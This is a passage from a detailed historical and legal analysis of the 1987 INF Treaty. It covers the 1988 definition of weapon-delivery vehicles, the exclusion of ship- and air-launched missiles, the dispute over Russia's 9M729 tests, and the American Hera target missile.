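Administration officials answered the same day that allowing such missiles "would have been a verification nightmare", and that the change would require new talks with the Soviet Union and could wreck the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval* reports that Carlucci had told the committee in January that NATO could still keep and modernise "a credible mix of nuclear and conventional forces" under the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had also endorsed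 the treaty.

An exemption would have applied to both countries. The Soviet Union had already tested a cruise missile, the SSC-X-4, and could have declared a version of it conventional and based it within reach of NATO's airfields. NATO would have had no good way to check whether that version was really conventional. Perle's amendment covered only cruise missiles, so it would have left the ban on the SS-20 and the other ballistic missiles intact. But it would have made one part of the treaty nearly unverifiable in exchange for a weapon that the Navy could already launch from ships.

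### Lasers and other future weapons

In April 1988 a different problem with the definition threatened to delay ratification. Both governments agreed that the treaty covered missiles with nuclear or high-explosive warheads. But the treaty was supposed to last indefinitely, and a missile might one day carry a laser, which damages its target from a distance instead of being delivered to it. It was debatable whether such a missile would be a "weapon-delivery vehicle".

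Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed that the Senate delay ratification until the two countries had amended the treaty to cover lasers and other new technologies explicitly. Dan Quayle, a Republican senator, had raised the issue with him. The White House objected that an amendment would reopen the negotiations just before Reagan's visit to Moscow at the end of May, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House Assails Nunn's Bid to Delay Missile Pact OK* reported. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had already sent Secretary of State George Shultz a letter agreeing that the ban included futuristic weapons, but Nunn complained that the letter contained new ambiguities.

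The dispute was partly about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. The Reagan administration had interpreted that treaty broadly, leaving more room to test defences based on new technologies, while Nunn defended the narrow reading. An official interviewed for an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers said that Nunn and his allies were using the INF debate to advance their side of the ABM quarrel, and called it "a red herring" that only caused delay. But the ABM quarrel also gave senators good reason for caution, since it showed how much could depend on a question about future technology that nobody had settled before ratification.

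In early May David Boren, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, listed four unresolved issues, the first being the lack of "a firmly agreed upon definition of a weapons delivery vehicle" (the Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote*). Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd postponed the floor debate. After hearing Glitman testify, Boren said the problems lay mainly between Washington and Moscow, not between the Senate and the White House (the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes*).

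A statement by the Senate alone would not have solved them. Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, explained that experts disagreed about whether an interpretation the Senate attached would bind the Soviet Union. When the Senate considered SALT II in 1979, committee staff argued that Soviet silence would count as consent to the Senate's reservations, while a group of Yale professors insisted on explicit agreement. Ericson advised the Senate to obtain explicit agreement on any point it wanted to bind Moscow to.

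The two governments defined "weapon-delivery vehicle" on 12 May 1988 through an exchange of notes, in which one government sets out a text and the other accepts it. The Los Angeles Times' *All INF Treaty Verification Snags Settled, Senate Told* reported that Max Kampelman signed for the United States and Viktor Karpov for the Soviet Union at the Soviet mission in Geneva. The notes, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describe a weapon-delivery vehicle as a ground-launched missile within the range limits that a party has flight-tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". They define a weapon as "any warhead, mechanism or device" that, "when directed against any target, is designed to damage or destroy it".

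Each part of the formula covers a case that the treaty's own wording had left uncertain:

| Wording in the notes | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| "carry or be used as" | A missile with no separate warhead that does its damage by crashing into the target |
| "any warhead, mechanism or device" | Lasers and other devices that nobody would call a warhead |
| "directed against" | A weapon that acts from a distance without reaching the target |
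| "current or future technologies" | Weapons that did not exist in 1988 |

Since "any target" would also include aircraft, satellites and incoming missiles, the notes repeat the treaty's exemption for missiles built solely to intercept such objects. They also confirm that the treaty "does not cover non-weapon-delivery vehicles", such as space rockets.

On 28 May the governments agreed in a further exchange that these understandings had the same force as the treaty, which gave Nunn essentially what he wanted without an amendment. The definition of a weapon therefore had a firmer legal basis than the State Department's letter about missile "configurations", which the Soviet Union had never accepted.

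The notes still left room for dispute, because whether a payload was a weapon now depended on what it was "designed" to do, while a missile's status still depended on tests and deployments, which the other side might observe. A payload's purpose is easy to establish for a nuclear warhead or a camera. It is harder for a powerful radio transmitter that disrupts electronics, because the owner could say that it only jams them and an accuser could say that it burns them out. Boren's list also included doubts about whether the United States could verify a ban on futuristic weapons, and a better definition could not remove those doubts.

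### What happened to the warheads and guidance sets

The treaty did not require either country to destroy any nuclear explosives. Before a missile arrived at the elimination site, its owner could remove the "nuclear warhead device" and the guidance elements. Crews had to crush or flatten the rest of the front section of each Pershing II and SS-20, including the SS-20's re-entry vehicles.

The State Department gave the Senate three reasons for not requiring the destruction of warheads and guidance sets. Destroying them would be "meaningless" unless the parties also stopped making new ones, which the treaty did not require. Warheads are small, so a ban on them would be extremely difficult to verify. The United States also wanted to keep the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, for its own use.

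When Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban in July 1987, the Soviet Union also demanded that the parties eliminate the warheads. It was especially interested in the American warheads for 72 Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to West Germany and were therefore outside a treaty between the two superpowers. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the Soviet Union made the wider demand mainly to justify its position on these missiles. In September the two sides agreed that each could remove its warheads before eliminating its missiles. Soviet negotiators raised the issue again but dropped it in Moscow on 22 and 23 October.

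Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the agreement had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling warheads, apart from separating them from the missiles. The treaty therefore destroyed the means of delivering nuclear warheads at short notice from land, but not the warheads themselves. The negotiators expected to be able to monitor missiles but not warheads, which is why the treaty, despite its name, banned conventionally armed missiles and left nuclear warheads intact.

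### The complaint about conventional missiles in Asia

Perle's objection came up again three decades later, this time about Asia. China had never joined the treaty and could build land-based missiles of any range, while the United States could not place missiles of the banned ranges, even conventional ones, on its Asian allies' territory.

Washington's first priority after leaving the treaty was the conventional weapon that Perle had wanted to keep. On 2 August 2019, the day the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to deploy American missiles of this kind soon. The Nation reported that he told journalists on a flight to Australia "how important an intermediate-range conventional weapon would be" in Asia. The Defense Department had requested nearly $100 million for fiscal 2020 to develop three types of intermediate-range missile, according to the Arms Control Association.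 In Europe, NATO's defence ministers had confirmed that June that the alliance had "no intention to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles", the Congressional Research Service notes.

This supports the complaint that the rule had a drawback. A treaty that banned only nuclear missiles would have let the United States put conventional ones in Japan or Guam without withdrawing. But there were other obstacles. Esper himself said deployment was probably years away, because the United States still had to develop the missiles and consult the allies who would host them.

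Defenders of the treaty replied that the United States could already strike the same targets with conventional missiles from ships and aircraft. The American Foreign Policy Council's *How to Rebalance US Global Security Cheaply*, which favoured withdrawal, acknowledges this argument but rejects it, arguing that more missiles would strengthen deterrence against Russia and China. The defenders' argument is strong for cruise missiles. One of the weapons Esper described was a ground-launched cruise missile derived from an existing air- or sea-launched one like the Tomahawk. The treaty had kept the United States from launching such a missile from the ground, but not from building it or using it from ships and aircraft. The remaining advantages of a land-based launcher are cost and convenience, since it does not take up space on a ship needed for other tasks.

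The reply is weaker for ballistic missiles. A Tomahawk flying at about 500 miles an hour takes roughly two hours to cover 1,000 miles, by which time a mobile target may have left. A ballistic missile can cover that distance in well under half an hour, but the Navy's long-range ballistic missiles all carried nuclear warheads. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld considered putting conventional warheads on some submarine-launched missiles to hit distant terrorist groups at short notice. Russia Matters describes this as a workaround, needed partly because the United States had no medium-range ground-based systems.

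Rumsfeld's plan would have brought back the problem the negotiators had avoided in 1987. A country that detected a missile launched from an American submarine could not have known whether the warhead was conventional or nuclear, and it would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

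## Ground launch: why sea and air missiles stayed legal

The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from the sea or from aircraft, though the Soviet Union had spent the first four years of the talks trying to include them. Because sea-launched missiles were not covered, Rumsfeld could consider conventional warheads for submarine missiles.

### The Soviet attempt to count ships and aircraft

In February 1982 the Soviet news agency TASS published Moscow's terms for an agreement. According to *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons* (Gellner 1982), the agreement would have to include every nuclear weapon with a combat radius of 1,000 kilometres or more that was in Europe, in adjacent waters, or intended for use in Europe. The Soviets counted about 1,000 such weapons on each side, and each side would cut to 600 by the end of 1985 and to 300 by the end of 1990.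 These terms covered a bomber in England or a cruise missile on a ship in the North Sea as well as a Pershing II in West Germany.

The Soviet case for counting aircraft had some logic, because American aircraft flying from British airfields or carriers could drop nuclear bombs on Soviet territory, and a limit on land-based missiles alone would leave that part of the threat in place. Counting aircraft also supported the Soviet claim that the two sides were already equal in Europe, which made the planned American missiles look like an attempt to gain an advantage. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) records the American reply that this balance rested on inflated figures for the bombs on NATO aircraft, and that a bomb on an aircraft was not equivalent to a warhead on a missile. The Soviet Union also weakened its argument by deploying more than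 100 additional SS-20s during the talks.

The proposed Soviet ceiling of 300 included British and French forces. By the Soviet count, those two countries had 162 missiles, which would have left 138 places for their bombers and all American systems combined. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles. The United States concluded that the proposal would keep its new missiles out of Europe while allowing the Soviet Union up to 300 SS-20s.

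Washington had separate reasons for leaving out aircraft. Many of its aircraft in Europe could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and NATO needed them to stop a conventional attack. The agency thought the Soviet ceiling would have removed almost all of them. Carrier aircraft, which the Soviet negotiators also wanted to count, had mainly conventional missions. According to Gellner, NATO had also decided in 1979 to leave aircraft out of the first stage because including them would make the talks too complex.

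This is hard to reconcile with the American position on payload. The United States gave up conventional ground-launched missiles because nobody could reliably tell them from nuclear ones, and bombers posed the same problem. But NATO had no conventional ground-launched cruise missiles in service, while its air defences and plans for a conventional war depended on aircraft it already had.

Despite the American refusal, Reagan offered in September 1983 to address Soviet concerns about aircraft. In 1985 his negotiators were willing to discuss equal limits on specified types of American and Soviet land-based aircraft, as long as the limits did not weaken NATO's conventional forces. On 9 July 1985 the Soviet delegation named the types it had in mind: three Soviet bombers and nine Western aircraft, including the American F-16 and F-111, the British Tornado and the French Mirage IV.

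Three months later the Soviet side almost dropped the subject of aircraft. Its informal offer of 14 October 1985 mentioned them only in passing, as something for a later stage, and according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency they played no further part in the Soviet approach to an agreement. In the same offer the Soviet Union accepted for the first time that some American cruise missiles could stay in Europe for a while. It seems to have judged that limiting the new missiles mattered more than reopening the question of aircraft that had been in Europe for years.

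The final treaty also left out two Soviet proposals that would have limited naval missiles. In April 1985 Moscow offered to stop deploying more of its SS-N-5 submarine missiles in or near Europe, along with SS-20s and SS-4s, if the United States halted its deployments. On 30 September it proposed banning all cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, including the US Navy's Tomahawks.

### What happened to sea-launched cruise missiles

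The two governments had earlier been willing to restrict both land-based and sea-based cruise missiles. A protocol to SALT II would have barred them, until the end of 1981, from deploying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres on either type of launcher. The INF negotiators chose a narrower ban despite this precedent.

The United States and the Soviet Union moved the naval missiles to the strategic weapons talks that led to the START treaty of July 1991. In a joint statement on 10 December 1987, two days after signing the INF Treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to find a way to limit long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. Verification was again the main obstacle. Inspectors would have had to board warships and submarines to tell a nuclear Tomahawk from a conventional one, and the US Navy's policy was to refuse to confirm or deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons.

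START therefore set no legal limit on these missiles. Instead, each government promised to declare every year how many nuclear SLCMs with ranges above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy, and to keep that number at or below 880. The declarations came with no inspections and were "politically binding", so breaking one would damage relations but not violate the treaty.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear Tomahawks, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. These unilateral decisions removed far more nuclear missiles from the sea than the START ceiling required, but each side could reverse them. In 2018 the Trump administration's nuclear policy review called for a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. Neither the declarations nor the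 withdrawals covered conventional Tomahawks.

### Whether the exclusion was a loophole

The negotiators knowingly left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union had asked for limits on ships and aircraft, failed to get them, and still signed a treaty whose definitions begin with "ground-launched". Both governments then promised to deal with naval missiles separately. Article VII also contains a paragraph on how to test such missiles on land, which would have been pointless if the parties had thought the treaty banned them.

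The better complaint is that the treaty favoured the United States, which had the stronger navy. In *After the INF Treaty*, Ryan (2017) quotes Vladimir Putin, who said in October 2017 that the treaty had amounted to "unilateral disarmament" by the Soviet Union, because the Americans had missiles on ships and aircraft and it did not. Putin added that Russia might have been tempted to cheat in those days, but that it now had such missiles too.

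By 1987 the Soviet Union had nuclear cruise missiles for both bombers (the Kh-55) and submarines (the SS-N-21), so Putin's complaint was wrong about nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed the SSC-X-4, the ground-launched relative of the SS-N-21, but kept the naval missile. The United States likewise gave up the ground-launched BGM-109G and kept the naval Tomahawk. Putin's complaint is fairer for conventional missiles. The US Navy could fire conventional Tomahawks at targets far inland in the 1991 Gulf War, and Russia did not show a comparable ability until 2015.

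### What the parties could launch from ships and aircraft

By the time the treaty ended, both countries could cover much of the banned range without a ground launcher.

| Missile | Launched from | Range | A documented use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomahawk (US cruise missile) | Ships and submarines | About 1,600 km for conventional versions, 2,500 km for the retired nuclear one | Two destroyers fired 59 at Shayrat air base in Syria in April 2017 |
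| Kalibr (Russian cruise missile) | Ships and submarines | More than 1,500 km | Ships in the Caspian Sea hit targets in Syria in October 2015 |
| Kh-101 (Russian cruise missile) | Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers | Estimates run from 2,500 to 4,500 km | Bombers fired it at targets in Syria in November 2015 |
| Kinzhal (Russian ballistic missile) | MiG-31K fighters | About 2,000 km according to Russia | Russia said it hit an underground arms depot in western Ukraine in March 2022 |

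The Kalibr strike shows how little the choice of launcher can matter to the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that these missiles flew more than 1,500 kilometres, which would have been illegal for a ground-launched missile. They were legal because they were fired from ships, although the Caspian is landlocked and some of the ships were corvettes small enough to use Russia's rivers and canals. To a commander in Syria, a missile from such a ship was much the same as one fired from a truck on the shore, which the treaty banned.

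Western analysts generally think the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile, is adapted from the ballistic missile that Russia fires from Iskander trucks. That ground-launched missile flies less than 500 kilometres and was legal under the treaty. The 2,000-kilometre range that Russia gives for the Kinzhal appears to include the distance the aircraft flies before releasing it. The treaty had no rule for adding the two distances because it did not cover air-launched missiles.

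A sea-launched cruise missile could also need little re-engineering to be launched from land. The United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher 16 days after the treaty ended. Jeremy Stocker of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had seen little military need for the United States to launch such missiles from land. In evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Consequences for UK Defence of INF Withdrawal* (2018), he said the country already had land-attack cruise missiles on many ships, which could get within range of any target in Russia it might want to hit.

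### What ground launchers still added

There are several reasons to think that ships and aircraft could not do all of this, and that the ban on ground launchers was therefore more than a minor loss for its parties.

A ground launcher costs much less than a warship. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology* describes the basic unit of the American BGM-109G force as a flight of 16 missiles on four launch trucks, with two mobile control centres. The 464 missiles NATO planned would have needed 29 flights, or 116 launch trucks. A large American destroyer has 96 launch tubes and costs around two billion dollars. Five destroyers could hold 464 Tomahawks, but they would have almost no room left for the missiles they need to defend themselves. If each carried Tomahawks in half its tubes, the Navy would need ten destroyers.

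*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, makes a similar point about Russia. It calls Russia's new ground-launched missiles "relatively low-cost and survivable" and says they allowed Russia to strike NATO without using up its strategic weapons or sea-launched cruise missiles. Coats was making a case against Russia and had reason to stress the danger, but his point about conserving other missiles is sound. A small corvette that has fired its missiles must return to port to reload before it can strike again.

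Mobile launchers are also hard to find. Douglas Barrie, a specialist in military aircraft and missiles at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the real advantage of a ground-launched cruise missile was that its owner could drive it around. An enemy would know where to strike a fixed launcher from the first day of a war. A truck is harder to find than an airfield or a surface ship, but a submarine is at least as hard to find as a truck, so a country with enough submarines would not need trucks just to protect its missiles from attack.

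Readiness depended heavily on the kind of missile. A cruise missile on a truck can stay within range of its targets all year, while ships rotate home and bombers have to take off and fly to a launch point. But it flies no faster than a cruise missile launched from a ship or bomber. Land-based ballistic missiles were much faster. Ryan writes that the SS-20 and the new American missiles meant either side could strike cities and bases throughout Europe in under ten minutes. That is true of the ballistic missiles, though not of the American cruise missiles, which needed hours. He argues that in 1987 there were few other ways to deliver a nuclear warhead so quickly over these distances, so removing the ground launchers greatly reduced the risk of a sudden attack.

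The last advantage was political. Gellner reports that many Europeans believed missiles they could see in Europe would deter the Soviet Union better than missiles in the United States. He also gives the obvious objection that if the Soviet Union would retaliate against American cities in either case, a president should be no more willing to fire from West Germany than from North Dakota. The objection is hard to answer logically, but the missiles still had value as a public commitment, because a government has to withdraw them from an ally's territory in public, while a ship can sail away overnight.

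The commitment was politically difficult to make. West Germany would accept the missiles only if at least one other country on the European continent did too, and the Netherlands postponed its share of the deployment from 1986 to 1988. The Congressional Research Service says nearly three million people protested across Europe in October 1983. An American destroyer carrying Tomahawks needed no vote in a European parliament, which made it easier to deploy but a weaker sign of commitment.

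Ships and aircraft made up for most of the reach lost to the ban, at least for cruise missiles, but for less of the loss in numbers and cost. They did little to replace fast land-based ballistic missiles, because the ballistic missiles on American submarines belonged to the strategic force. The ban therefore had its largest military effect on the SS-20 and the Pershing II, the missiles that had worried each side most.

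Russia's later conduct offers some support for this view. If the American charge over the 9M729 is correct, Russia risked the treaty to build a ground-launched cruise missile when it already had the Kalibr. But its reasons may have had little to do with the military value of trucks. Barrie suggested to the committee that two Russian design companies were competing for work, or that the army wanted a long-range missile of its own. Stocker thought the main motive was probably the missiles of China and other countries near Russia's borders, which the treaty did not limit.

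### How the treaty let navies test on land

The line between ground and sea was hardest to police during flight testing, because navies often launch new missiles from land, which is cheaper than using a ship and lets engineers place instruments around the launcher. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2014 Russian press report about a cruise missile that had flown 2,600 kilometres the year before. A source in the Russian defence ministry said it was a naval missile and the ministry had used a ground platform to save money and make data easier to collect.

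Without an exemption, such a launch would have made a legal naval missile look like a banned GLCM. Paragraph 11 of Article VII prevents this. According to the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, both countries needed the paragraph so that they could use launchers on land to test missiles outside the ban, among them SLCMs and the ballistic missiles carried by submarines. It sets four conditions:

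1. The owner does not intend to use the missile from the ground.
2. The launch takes place at a test site.
3. The launcher is fixed and serves only for tests.
4. The launcher is distinguishable from the launchers of banned missiles.

Satellite images can help to check the last three by showing what is at a test site, whether a launcher moves and how its shape compares with known types. But Ryan points out that the treaty does not say the distinguishing features have to be visible and permanent, although most methods of verification depend on that.

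The first condition is different because it depends on the owner's plans for the missile. Elsewhere the drafters avoided such rules and relied on tests and deployments. They could hardly do so here, because a naval cruise missile and a future ground-launched one can look identical on the same test stand. The only difference at that point is where the owner plans to deploy them.

A country could therefore use Paragraph 11 to cover the early development of a banned missile. It could show that the engine, fuel supply and guidance worked in long flights from a fixed stand, and no outsider could show that it intended the missile for anything but a ship. It would still need to test the missile from a truck, and that test could not meet the paragraph's conditions.

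### The two kinds of 9M729 test

The United States says that Russia did exactly this. In the account that Coats gave to reporters, a Russian design bureau called Novator probably began work on the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. Flight tests started late in that decade and finished by 2015. They fell into two groups:

| Launcher | Distance flown | How it could look lawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | "Well over" 500 km | A test of a naval or air-launched missile under paragraph 11 |
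| Mobile | Under 500 km | A test of a ground-launched missile with a range below the treaty's minimum |

Coats said Russia had used the same missile in both groups, and he thought it had designed the programme to hide this. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) said the story was less straightforward than many had assumed from earlier accounts, which had suggested a simple long-range flight from a mobile launcher. It presented this as part of the reason the Obama administration had not published clear proof.

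The pattern also helps explain why the United States took so long to accuse Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about a cruise missile test in 2008 but at first had no reason to think it was illegal. Russia was free to develop a new missile for ships or aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence established only later in the test series that this missile was meant for ground launch. The administration mentioned its concern to Congress in 2011, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014.

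Suppose that the American facts are right, and that the missile flew 2,000 kilometres from a fixed stand and later 300 kilometres from a truck. (These distances are invented, because the United States has not published the real ones.) The treaty's rules then apply as follows:

1. The launch from the truck makes the missile ground-launched. Paragraph 11 cannot protect this flight, because the launcher is mobile.
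2. If the missile carried a warhead or a dummy one, it is a weapon-delivery vehicle.
3. Its range is the distance it can cover before it runs out of fuel, so stopping after 300 kilometres does not make it a 300-kilometre missile. The flight from the fixed stand has shown that it can cover at least 2,000.
4. The type rules extend the result to every missile of the type and to every launcher of the type that fired it.

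The truck launch is thus a breach by itself despite its short distance, because the long flight is evidence of the missile's range. The long flight also loses the protection of paragraph 11, because a missile that Russia intended for ground use never met the paragraph's first condition. Both groups of tests were therefore unlawful, although each looked lawful on its own.

Under the treaty, a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel capacity, so Russia's missile would have been in breach even without the long flights. But an accuser would then have found its range very hard to prove. Russia presumably needed the long flights to trust the missile, but they also gave the United States its best evidence.

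Some observers suggested a milder explanation, that Russia had fired a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, noted that even one launch of the Kalibr from a mobile land-based launcher would make it a ground-launched cruise missile under the treaty. Such a launch would have been a violation, though perhaps a careless one. Gottemoeller rejected the idea that the American complaint was about a technical breach like this, and a single mistaken launch would not explain the several years of tests that American officials described.

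The argument depends on both groups of tests having used the same type of missile. If the long flights were tests of a Kalibr and the short ones tests of a different missile with a smaller fuel tank, Russia broke no rule. This is a realistic possibility, since Coats himself said that the 9M729 closely resembled other Novator missiles of the same period and that Russia had tested permitted ones from the same site. He took this as deliberate cover, but it also means that an outsider would struggle to tell the programmes apart. Barrie told the House of Commons Defence Committee that there was "no smoking gun" in public, only considerable circumstantial evidence that the American charge was correct.

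Russia's denial did not address the long flights. On 26 November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, called the charge a fabrication. He based his figure of less than 480 kilometres on a flight on 18 September 2017, which he said had taken the 9M729 to its maximum range. By the American timeline, that flight took place about two years after the test programme had ended, when the first units already had the missile. It could not show what had happened in earlier tests, and Russia gave the public no way to check how much fuel the missile had carried. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer questions about the launches from the fixed stand.

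On 23 January 2019 Russia showed the 9M729's launch canister to foreign military attachés and reporters. Russian officials said the missile was slightly longer than the 9M728, an older cruise missile for the Iskander system, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not give it more range. American officials stayed away and argued that displaying a canister could not establish the missile's range. They were right under the treaty's definition, because range depended on how much fuel the missile could carry.

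Two months earlier Heather Williams, a lecturer in defence studies at King's College London, had told the British committee that technical experts thought an inspection of the fuel tank could show whether the missile's range was illegal. Stocker replied that Russia would hardly agree to an inspection if it knew in advance that it would fail. That assumes Russia was guilty, since an innocent Russia would have had good reason to allow one. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian diplomats did offer to demonstrate that the 9M729 could not fly to a banned range, at a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019. In return they wanted a similar demonstration about the American launchers in Romania. The United States rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

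## Target missiles and the exemption for research rockets

Russia had its own complaints about American compliance, and the oldest concerned the rockets that the United States fired as targets in missile-defence tests. To test a defence against an intermediate-range missile, engineers need a target that flies like one, but the treaty banned ground-launched missiles of that range.

In 1991 Congress called for a defence against missiles fired at American forces abroad or at allies. The U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command's *TMD Extended Test Range Final EIS* (1994), an environmental study of possible test sites, sets out the requirements for testing it. The Army wanted targets that resembled real threats and flew up to about 1,207 kilometres (750 miles), and it expected about 100 test flights between 1995 and 2000. It preferred to hold some over land, where crews could recover the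 debris. Few American ranges were long enough, so the Army considered launching targets into the White Sands range in New Mexico from as far away as Utah.

The distance matters mainly because it determines the target's speed. If one ignores the air and the curve of the earth, the speed a ballistic missile needs is the square root of its range multiplied by the acceleration of gravity:

√(9.8 m/s² × 1,000,000 m) ≈ 3.1 km/s

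√(9.8 m/s² × 499,000 m) ≈ 2.2 km/s

A legal missile with a range of 499 kilometres would therefore reach its target at a speed about 30 per cent lower than one with a range of 1,000 kilometres. A more powerful rocket fired on a steep arc could reach the higher speed and still land within 500 kilometres, keeping its tested range legal. But it would come down at a steeper angle than the missile it was supposed to imitate.

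### What the treaty allowed

Paragraph 3 of Article VII exempts interceptors only if they were "developed and tested solely" for interception (Reagan Library, 1987). If a party tested an interceptor against a target on the ground, every interceptor of that type would lose the exemption. The United States later relied on this paragraph to exempt its Aegis Ashore interceptors.

Paragraph 3 does not cover target missiles, because a target does not intercept anything. In an intercept test, the interceptor and the target each need their own legal basis. Writers have sometimes cited the paragraph in defence of targets, as Thomas Moore, a former staff member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014).

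For targets, that basis is paragraph 12, which covers "booster systems". A party may launch one over a banned distance without the launch counting as a missile test if it meets these conditions:

1. The booster uses only existing types of stages.
2. Its stages are different from those of the missiles listed in Article III.
3. The party uses it only for research and development, "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves".
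4. The party has no more than 35 launchers for such boosters at any one time.
5. The launchers are fixed, stand above ground and are located at declared research sites.

Article IX also requires ten days' notice of the date and place of each launch. In a December 2017 fact sheet, the State Department interpreted "existing" to mean that a stage had to be of a type that existed on 1 June 1988, when the treaty entered into force. DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces the fact sheet.

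These conditions made it harder to develop a weapon under cover of research. A party could not use the exemption to develop a new rocket stage, and a fixed launcher in the open at a known site would be easy to destroy in a war. However, paragraph 12 limits the number of launchers but not the number of boosters, so a party could stockpile as many rockets as it liked. The paragraph also exempts the research sites from inspection.

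The United States had wanted the exemption. According to the State Department's analysis, which the White House sent to the Senate, paragraph 12 was "essential" for continuing American research on "strategic reentry vehicles and defensive systems".

Paragraph 2 of Article VI, the rule on look-alike stages that protected the SS-25, did not help research boosters because it applied only to missiles outside the treaty's limits. According to the analysis, the United States had the same right for one stage of its Pershing missiles. Paragraph 12, by contrast, requires a research booster's stages to be "different" from those of the listed missiles, but does not specify whether they must differ on the outside, on the inside or both.

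### The Hera target

Russia objected most to Hera, a target missile that first flew at White Sands in April 1995. Its builders used the second and third stages of the Minuteman II, a retired American intercontinental missile. Without the Minuteman's large first stage, these formed an intermediate-range rocket weighing about 11 tonnes. Hera reportedly also used guidance parts from Pershing II missiles that the United States had eliminated under the treaty.

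Russia had some reason to look closely at Hera, because removing a stage from an intercontinental missile is a practical way to make an intermediate-range weapon. The Oreshnik was probably made this way from a Yars-type missile. The United States could hardly answer that Hera was simply a Minuteman, a type that had flown far beyond 5,500 kilometres, because its own 1988 letter to the Senate had said that a missile with a different combination of stages could count as a new type.

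Hera's tested range determined whether the treaty applied. Between 1997 and 2004 the United States launched a dozen Heras from Fort Wingate towards White Sands, about 300 kilometres away and also in New Mexico. Those flights alone would have left Hera below the treaty's 500-kilometre minimum, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it also flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russian officials put the figure slightly above 1,000. Both distances are within the banned range, so Hera needed either the exemption or proof that it was not a weapon-delivery vehicle.

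| Condition | How it applies to Hera |
| --- | --- |
| Existing types of stages | The Minuteman II stages were in service long before 1988, but the builders modified them |
| Stages different from those of listed missiles | Met, because the reported Pershing II parts were for guidance and were not a stage |
| Used only to test other objects | Disputed |
| No more than 35 launchers, fixed, above ground and at declared sites | Met, according to the State Department |
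| Ten days' notice | The State Department says it sent Russia notifications |

The modifications could have caused more trouble than they did, because engineers replaced the steering system of the old second stage and the treaty has no rule for how much a party can change a stage before it becomes a new type. A new steering system seems too small a change to create one, since the motor determines a rocket's range.

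The Pershing II parts attracted more attention, probably because they came from a missile the treaty had named. But the treaty let each side reuse guidance sets, so putting them in Hera was lawful if Hera itself was lawful. The origin of the parts does not help decide whether it was.

### Khromov's argument

Gennady Khromov, who had taken part in the INF negotiations, called Hera an unprecedentedly "gross violation" in armscontrol.ru's *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (2000). He took the "objects" in the third condition, on what a research booster may test, to mean payloads that a booster carries into the upper atmosphere or above it. A missile defence, he wrote, "is tested against missile rather than payload". On this view, the defence was tested against Hera itself rather than an experiment it carried, and the treaty banned missiles of that kind.

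Khromov quoted the condition only as far as the words "to test objects". The words he left out, "other than the booster systems themselves", weaken his case. In an intercept test, the United States tests an interceptor and the radars that guide it, both of which are objects other than the booster. Paragraph 12 does not require the object to travel on the rocket.

Khromov's reading is still reasonable. Boosters normally carry something, so a reader would expect a "booster system" to have a payload. He may also have known what the Soviet negotiators thought they were agreeing to, although he cited no record of the talks. The State Department's analysis supports the American case, because it mentioned research on "defensive systems" before either country had ratified the treaty. But it was one party's explanation, and research on defences could also mean launching an experimental sensor on a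 booster.

The strength of his objection also depends on what the interceptor is meant to hit. If the target releases a dummy warhead and the interceptor aims at that, the booster has delivered a test payload in the sense Khromov accepted. If the interceptor aims at the whole missile, his description fits better. The Army's study refers to research on how much damage would stop "a theater missile or its warhead", so the Army's programme dealt with both.

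A narrower Russian charge is harder to answer. According to Interfax's *Russia Wants U.S. To End Hera Ballistic Missile Production* (2000), unnamed Russian sources said that the United States had at first tested Hera "as a separate unit", apparently meaning without an interceptor. If such a flight was meant to find out whether the new rocket worked, the United States was testing the booster itself, which the third condition forbids. The State Department interprets the condition the same way, writing in its fact sheet that the missile "must not be used to test its own booster system".

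The Russian sources gave no date or details, and the same report wrongly says that the INF Treaty required the elimination of the Minuteman II. But the charge is plausible. The Army's study counted "a target missile flight" by itself as a test event, so the Army expected to fly some targets without interceptors. Firing an expensive interceptor at a target that had never flown would also be wasteful.

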